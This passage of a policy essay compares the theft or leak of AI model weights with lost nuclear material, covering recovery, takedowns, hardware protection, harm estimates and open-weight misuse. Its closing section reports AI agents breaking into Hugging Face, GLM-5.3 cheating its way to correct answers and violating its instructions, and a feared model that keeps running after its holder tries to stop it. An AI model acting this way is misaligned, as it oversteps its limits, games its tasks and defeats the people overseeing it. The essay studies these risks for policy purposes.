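| 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10 |

To have a 90% chance of recovering all 100 copies, the developer would need a 99.9% chance of recovering each one. Partial recovery also helps much less than it does with physical weapons. If an army recovers 90 of 100 stolen shells, the thieves are left with a tenth of what they took, but if a developer recovers 90 of 100 copies, ten people still have the whole model and can copy it again.

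Real copies are not independent. If one thief keeps every copy in the same room, the police may seize them all at once, so the chance of full recovery is much better than the formula gives. But 90% is very generous for files on strangers' computers in many countries. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Many of those were probably repeat or automated downloads, but even a small fraction of them would be far too many copies to track down.

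Nobody can prove that a file no longer exists anywhere. An inspector can watch someone wipe one disk but cannot check others that the person never mentions. PowerSchool, an American company that stores school records, paid hackers who had broken into its systems in December 2024 and received a video that appeared to show them deleting the stolen data. Five months later, someone was using the same data to demand money from school districts.

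### Takedown notices and revoked keys

Developers already use takedown notices, which had mixed results after the NovelAI, LLaMA and Claude Code leaks. Under American copyright law, a website avoids liability for a user's upload if it promptly removes the file after a valid complaint. The user can object, and the site can then restore the file unless the owner goes to court. The process is cheap and works well against large, law-abiding sites, but not against private copies.

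The legal basis is also uncertain. American copyright protects works by human authors, but an algorithm produces a model's weights. A developer might rely on trade secret law instead, but that protection is hard to keep once the weights are widely available online.

A court order carries heavier penalties, but the court must be able to identify and reach the person it is ordering. In May 2013 the US State Department told a group in Texas to remove its plans for a 3D-printed pistol from the internet. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. Casper and colleagues likewise see no reliable way to stop people from sharing copies of an AI model after its developer has withdrawn it.

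Revoking access works much better while the developer still hosts the model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download that model's weights and run their own copy.

A developer can get some of the same control over copies on customers' machines by encrypting the weights and supplying the key separately. If it stops supplying the key, the customer's file is useless the next time the machine starts. This fails if the customer, or someone who has broken into the customer's systems, can save a decrypted copy.

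### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Confidential computing is meant to prevent people from saving a decrypted copy of a model's weights. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip uses this key to sign a report on which software is running, and the developer's server checks the report. If the software is approved, the server sends the key for the weights, and the chip decrypts them in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

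Nvidia has built this technology into its main data-centre chips since the H100, but using it to protect a company's most valuable weights is still partly a goal in 2026. Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, above the special tamper-proof module for weights. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security services, though the ranking came from outside experts.

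Physical attacks have already defeated some of these protections. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from software running in the protected area on AMD processors, and recovered the keys used to sign reports on Intel processors. With those signing keys they could forge reports and make it look as if software was running under Nvidia's protection when it wasn't. The attack would be difficult in a guarded data centre, but quite practical for someone who owns the machine or has captured it.

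Hardware protection also has to cover every place where the weights are stored or used. Researchers training or studying a model may work with unprotected copies, and a thief who gets one can run it on any suitable chip. RAND notes that most work with a model doesn't require the ability to read all its weights. A developer can therefore give most employees an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it.

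*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants a "permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that a country would want even its rivals to use. Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear warheads, but a similar lock on a model's weights might cover only some of the copies.

### Safeguards inside the model

If a thief gets a readable copy of a model, the remaining protection has to be in the weights. Fine-tuning can undo its safeguards, so Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make undoing them slow and expensive. People have already modified thousands of open-weight language models specifically to remove safeguards, and published the modified models.

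Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising method, but the results vary. Some researchers have greatly reduced what models know about biological weapons, and in a 2025 experiment the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. That experiment's filter also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain the difference, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or what it cost.

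Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes material on a whole area of science or engineering. It works less well for a narrow topic, or for a general tendency such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is especially awkward to filter because a model that can find software flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker. A developer that removed this knowledge would give up much of what its customers pay for.

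Losing a filtered model to terrorists is less dangerous than losing an unfiltered one, but thieves with money can try to train the missing knowledge back in, and a state could probably succeed. Filtering therefore protects best against small groups without AI researchers.

Staged release can postpone the problem. A developer that intends to publish a model can first offer it through its own servers, see how people misuse it, and cancel or change the release if necessary.

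### A plan for the day after a theft

American plans for a missing nuclear weapon focus on getting it back, but a useful plan for a stolen AI model would focus on protecting the people it might harm. Officials would need to find out quickly what the model can do, warn the companies whose software it could attack, and ask suppliers of DNA or chemicals to watch for suspicious orders. They would also have to decide how much to tell the public, since an announcement could help other thieves find a copy.

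The American government was not ready for this in 2024. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, noted that its National Preparedness Report didn't cover AI risks. They recommended a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills, a hotline and auditors stationed inside AI companies. They also called for better protection of model weights, because a leak could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond.

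Gekker and colleagues' 2026 survey suggests that much of this work remains. Experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance, and plans for responding to security incidents third in cost-effectiveness. Deterrence might persuade a state not to steal a model, or not to publish one it had stolen, but it requires evidence of who did it, and covert copying may leave none.

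Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting the theft of a high-risk model's weights within five days of learning about it. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to report certain incidents, but it covers the theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, by which time it may be too late to warn likely victims.

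### Denying access or preparing for it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should keep dangerous models away from rogue actors, much as they do with bomb material. Toner, an AI policy researcher, summarises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as tracking advanced chips, securing model weights, and building safeguards into AI systems. She shares their worry that advanced models could help terrorists hack vital infrastructure or release a new disease, and that a single attack could kill millions, but she disagrees with trying to deny access indefinitely.

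Securing weights against a determined state would be a huge undertaking. RAND's framework has five security levels, each for a more capable attacker, from hobbyists at the lowest to the most capable intelligence operations at the highest. Those operations can involve more than 1,000 people and last for years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what the highest level could require. Weights would be kept in fortress-like data centres with no connection to outside networks. The developer would have to check its hardware for hidden flaws, run lengthy background checks on its staff and keep monitoring them.

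Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told the magazine that only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would face these rules. But he said there was no reliable way to put an AI system online and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. A company would therefore struggle to reach the highest level of security while selling access to the same model.

Securing the weights also leaves the ideas behind them exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better, some of which an employee could pass on in a brief conversation. Protecting these from the most capable states could mean restricting travel and remote work. Losing a technique is less serious than losing the weights, because a rival would still have to train a model, but the technique could make that model much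 cheaper.

Nuclear history gives supporters of prevention some encouragement. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, attributes this to security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against getting the bomb. The rules were weak at first, and governments took about three decades to strengthen them, so Robichaud thinks weak early rules for AI are no reason to despair. But these pressures work mainly on governments, since a terrorist group has no alliance to lose and is unlikely to care about the norm.

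Several critics think the nuclear comparison misdirects policy. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them and competitors will eventually make their own. Export controls on chips therefore only delay competitors, and governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

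In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) add that inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas software leaves no comparable trace. This is true inside a plant that inspectors can enter, but much less true of a shielded container in a city, or of Iran's bombed sites while inspectors are kept out. The nuclear system also depends on access and cooperation, so its advantage over AI is smaller than Afina and Lewis suggest, though still large.

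In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips. Once a developer has published a model, they think very little can stop its spread, so governments should focus on how states behave. They cite the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Within a few years, American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise. Such a promise also would not bind a criminal gang with a stolen model, even if both governments kept it.

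Toner objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a government that wanted to keep a particular ability from terrorists would have to control ever cheaper and more common equipment. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion because ordinary soil contains a little. She thinks chip controls make more sense as a way to limit who can build the largest training clusters.

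She would rather use the time before an ability becomes widespread, which she calls the adaptation buffer. In cybersecurity, that could mean helping power companies and other essential services replace weak defences, and giving defenders the best models first. Against disease, governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and get better at detecting outbreaks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread. The paper recommends adaptation alongside limits on spread, which become less practical as more companies build advanced models.

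Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that restricting models relies on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break, and that it delays attackers by a few months at most. Better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids, they say, would help against any attacker, with or without AI. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws have been free for years, and that defenders have made good use of them. But they concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that the American government has a poor record of funding and coordinating this kind of defensive work. That record is a serious weakness, because their plan depends on the government doing both.

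The best reply from supporters of prevention is that it gives people time to adapt. A hospital can't replace its old software in a week, and a new vaccine takes longer still. For some threats, a few extra months could save many lives even if the restriction eventually fails. For this reason, Toner supports keeping new models private for a while before equivalent ones become freely available. She says many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want a delay of a year or two. Her best argument against a permanent ban is that it would have to become more and more intrusive while working less and less well.

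AI companies have much of the control over how long the buffer lasts. As Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risk. In the earlier example of an unreleased model, defenders would have about seven months before everyone had something similar, but only if the developer told them about the model's abilities at the start.

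A theft removes this buffer against the thief. Defenders may still have most of it against everyone else if the thief is a state that keeps the model to itself, but they have none if the thief publishes the weights. Preventing theft therefore matters a good deal even if every dangerous ability will eventually spread. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and the buffers in 2026 are short. Seven months is enough to fix many known software flaws, but not to rebuild a country's hospital computer systems.

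## How does the likely harm from a lost model compare with that from lost materials?

A stolen radioactive source will probably do far less harm than a bomb's worth of uranium or a published copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). It is harder to say whether the uranium or the model would do more harm. That depends mostly on how much the model increases someone's chance of killing a great many people, and the best experiments on this question have produced conflicting results.

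### A rough calculation

Four numbers multiplied together give a rough measure of the harm to expect from a loss:

expected harm = chance of misuse × number of holders × uses per holder × added harm per use

The chance of misuse is the chance that the item reaches at least one person or group able and willing to misuse it. The holders are all such people or groups that it reaches. Added harm is harm beyond what a holder could do with tools already available, so a stolen model that is no better than a free one adds almost none, however many criminals run it.

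The inputs in the table are illustrative, and only the 0.4% is based on data. The harm is in dollars, counting each death as $10 million, a little less than the value American regulators use when they weigh the cost of safety rules.

| Case | Chance of misuse | Holders | Uses per holder | Added harm per use | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen radioactive source | 0.4% | 1 | 1 | $1 billion | $4 million |
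| Uranium for one bomb | 1% | 1 | 1 | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Model that a state steals and keeps | 100% | 1 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Published model, ordinary crime | 100% | 1,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Published model, mass killing | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | $10 trillion | $10 billion |

The 0.4% comes from the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the IAEA's database. There is no public record of anyone setting off a dirty bomb with material from any of them. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n tries, its true rate is no more than about 3/n, which here is 3/730. Many stolen sources are too weak for a dirty bomb, though, so the chance that a strong one would be used in one could be higher.

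The uranium row assumes a bomb that kills 100,000 people. The last row assumes that a group kills a million people, most likely with a disease, in an attack it could not have carried out without the model. The two rows for a published model add up to $11 billion, just above the figure for uranium.

That near-tie depends on the assumed 0.1% chance of a mass killing. If the chance were below about 0.09%, the uranium's total would exceed the published model's. At 0.01%, the model's total would fall to $2 billion, and ordinary crime would have to cost more than nine times what the table assumes to put the model back ahead. At the table's 0.1%, costlier crime would only widen the model's lead. The radioactive source's figure would have to rise 2,500-fold to match the uranium's.

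The formula leaves out accidents, which caused nearly all the recorded harm from lost sources. A 1% chance of an accident costing $100 million would add $1 million to the first row, which wouldn't change the ranking. The formula also treats every use as equally harmful, but the first few attacks on a piece of software may prompt its maker to fix the flaw they exploit, so that later attacks do less harm.

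### What people do with open-weight models

Open-weight models are the closest thing to an experiment on leaked models, because anyone can run them without safeguards or monitoring, just as anyone could run a stolen model that the thief published.

The clearest harm so far is sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Most hosted services refuse these requests, so freely available weights add a lot to this harm.

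Fraud is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or serious it is. Victims seldom learn which model a criminal used. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted service can label its model's output, whereas someone running their own copy can remove the labels. Scammers wrote convincing messages long before AI, so the added harm per fraud may be small even if the number of frauds is large.

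Some attackers have built open-weight models into their hacking tools. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program called LAMEHUG, which it linked to Russian military hackers. The program used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The model probably added little harm, because a programmer could have written the same commands in advance.

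Criminals have also avoided the cost of running a model by hijacking other people's. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. If such hijacking becomes common, server costs will stop fewer people from using a stolen model.

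### A stand-in for a leaked Mythos

The public release of GLM-5.3 is the closest evidence of what a leak of a dangerous hacking model would do. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and within five months Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is almost as good at hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, each model had 410 attempts to build an attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

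Lambert argued in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than suddenly raising the risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. A run of serious software flaws then emerged, along with reports of a very large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert cautioned that the theft is weak evidence about AI because cryptocurrency firms have always suffered hacks. He mostly stood by his view, but admitted he was nervous and thought "fine" might understate how expensive the period of adjustment would be.

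The comparison probably understates the harm an April leak would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for months. Fasano and colleagues report that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Attackers with a leaked copy in April would have faced software that nobody had yet checked this way.

The Firefox experiment at Epoch AI gives some idea of how many times one holder could use such a model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the total spending on Firefox at over $100,000, most of it on preparation and early tests. Each attack then cost only about $1,000, so a group that can afford the preparation can afford many attacks. Each attack could work on many people, since Firefox has about 200 million users.

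But the attacker still has to lure people to a malicious website and then make money from the files it steals. The researchers also spent about $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome without success. They think better instructions or a stronger model might have worked, so the failure is only modestly reassuring. Even so, success against one browser is weak evidence of how many other targets the same model can break.

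### How much models help novices with biology

The largest laboratory trial found little benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

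Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, though the AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps. Pooling the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

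Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

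*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both trials, suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That seems right, because a novice can get an excellent explanation of a procedure and still fail at it for lack of practice.

The choice between the two results is enough to change the ranking in the table. Suppose that without the model there is a 0.1% chance that some group carries out the mass killing. The model's contribution is then:

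added chance = 0.1% × (multiplier − 1)

With the laboratory multiplier of 1.4, the added chance is 0.04%, and the published model's total is $5 billion, half the figure for uranium. With the computer-based multiplier of 4.16, the added chance is about 0.32%, and the total is about $33 billion, more than three times the figure for uranium. Neither trial measured anyone's chance of completing an attack, so these multipliers are only proxies. An attack needs both planning and laboratory work, which is a reason to lean towards the lower figure, at least for novices. Someone who already has the laboratory skills may gain more from better planning.

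Both trials also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more useful than further argument about the original.

Other trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two earlier laboratory trials had only 8 and 10 participants. A 2024 exercise with 15 teams found no significant benefit from AI, while a later trial reported a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.7-fold gain with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these studies concern biology, so there is much less evidence about chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's difficulty making sarin in quantity suggests that practical work would be an obstacle with chemical weapons too.

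All these multipliers compare AI with the internet, but a would-be attacker today can also use hosted and free models. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so a stolen copy would have added little for them. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several did so in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. As safeguards on hosted models improve, a thief gains more from a copy without them.

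Free models reduce the harm that a stolen model is likely to add, because the thief gains only what the free models can't already do. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, used this reasoning before releasing its model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, which was already free to download, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The novices with Beam scored lower on expert criteria covering 14 parts of a workable plan, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

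Comparing a new model with the latest free one is the right way to measure the risk its release adds, but it can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones.

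### Many small losses or one enormous one

The lost uranium and the published model have similar average harm, but that harm is distributed very differently. On the table's figures, the uranium has a 99% chance of causing no harm and a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. The model almost certainly causes some harm, mostly through thefts and frauds spread over many victims. It would therefore usually do more damage than the uranium.

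A radioactive source can contaminate a district, but the amount of material in the capsule limits the harm. Even the expensive clean-up at Goiânia came to an end. The harm from a nuclear bomb would be terrible but also limited, because a thief with one significant quantity of uranium could probably set off only one explosion.

Banks, insurers and police already deal with fraud and the other kinds of ordinary harm that a lost model can cause. They can raise prices, refund victims and fix software as losses mount. None of these measures works against a disease that is already spreading, and the harm it can do is not limited in the way a bomb's is by its size. A government that plans only for the typical loss from a stolen model will put too much effort into preventing fraud and too little into preventing the rare attack that accounts for most of the expected deaths.

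### Theft by a state and public release

In the table, a model that a state steals and keeps does about a hundredth of the harm of one that a thief publishes. The state is a single holder, and its spies could do much of the damage without the model. The state also has territory and an economy that others can retaliate against, so it has less reason than a terrorist group to attempt a mass killing.

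This changes if the state cannot keep its copy secure. With a 5% chance of that copy leaking, the extra expected harm is:

5% × $11 billion = $550 million

That is more than five times the harm from the state's own use. The state might also let its companies distil the stolen model. If they published the results, some of the model's abilities would spread without any leak.

Theft by a state could be the greater danger in one case. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a state with sole possession of AI far beyond human ability might gain overwhelming military power. Theft is unlikely to give a state sole possession, because the developer keeps the original. It is more likely to leave two rivals with the same model, which could still be dangerous if it makes each of them rush to get ahead again. The table does not include that risk.

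*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to worry less about both kinds of loss. Many recent models improve their answers by computing for longer. In the paper's example, developers hold training spending at roughly GPT-4's level but spend a hundred times as much on running the model. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model and would still have to pay the running costs, which make up most of the total. These costs would deter a small gang much more than a state, so they would reduce the danger of publication more than the danger of espionage. But developers are still improving training as well, and a thief gets those improvements for free.

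### Has a leaked model ever caused a catastrophe?

No public evidence connects a catastrophe to a leaked model. CFG's *Beyond the binary* accepts that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety.

The record is too short to rule out a 10% annual chance of catastrophe, because at that rate three years would pass without one about 73% of the time. The models that leaked in 2022, 2023 and 2024 were also weak by today's standards, and downloadable models with hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview have existed only since August 2026. Investigators might also not recognise a case, because someone who plans an attack with a private copy leaves no log with the developer.

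The record counts against predictions of immediate disaster. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. Criminals have had something similar for several months, and so far the result looks more like a heavy workload for security teams. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, treats the first big attack as still to come and makes nine testable predictions about it. Testable predictions are a better way to argue about a rare danger than pointing to the years without an attack. No terrorist seems to have built a bomb from stolen uranium either, and few people think that is a reason to stop guarding it.

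### Benefits for defenders and researchers

A leaked model can do some good, which is hardly true of a stolen warhead. Security staff can use it to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which fixed it. Casper and colleagues also credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

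Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders gain more from AI cyber tools than attackers do, because defenders are far more numerous, have more chips, and can check software before releasing it. In his view, skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. He notes that AI capable of writing deceptive messages has been available for years without transforming crime.

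His case is strongest for large software companies that can fix a flaw within days. A small hospital may have no one to install the fix, and an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't yet installed it. The argument also applies poorly to biology, where defences take much longer to prepare.

The formula could also subtract benefits, but to be fair it should include only the added benefit, as it does with harm. Defenders can usually get the same abilities from a hosted model, and a developer can give them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Many companies and universities would also hesitate to run a stolen model for legal reasons that would not deter a criminal. A leak therefore probably helps defenders less than a deliberate release of the same model would, and it comes without the warning that a planned release allows.

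### A model that acts on its own

The formula assumes that harm requires a person to misuse the item. That is a safe assumption for uranium, but the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that it may not hold for a capable AI agent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete multi-stage attacks and that, in separate tests, it violated its instructions. Someone who downloads such a model and gives it an innocent task might set off an attack without intending to.

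Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, thinks people are reading too much into recent failures at leading AI companies. He blames badly built test environments, which years-old security standards could have prevented, and denies that the models outsmarted the people containing them. He may well be right about the cause. But a thief or hobbyist who gets hold of a model's weights is unlikely to build a safer environment than a leading AI company did, so his explanation offers little reassurance about lost models.

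A file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips, so even an accident of this kind needs a person to start it. After that, a careless holder could be as dangerous as a malicious one, and there are many more careless people. The worst case is a model that acquires its own computing power and keeps running after its holder tries to stop it. There seems to be no public case of this. The agent that Markovic describes already takes over other people's models, but criminals built it to do this and profit from it.
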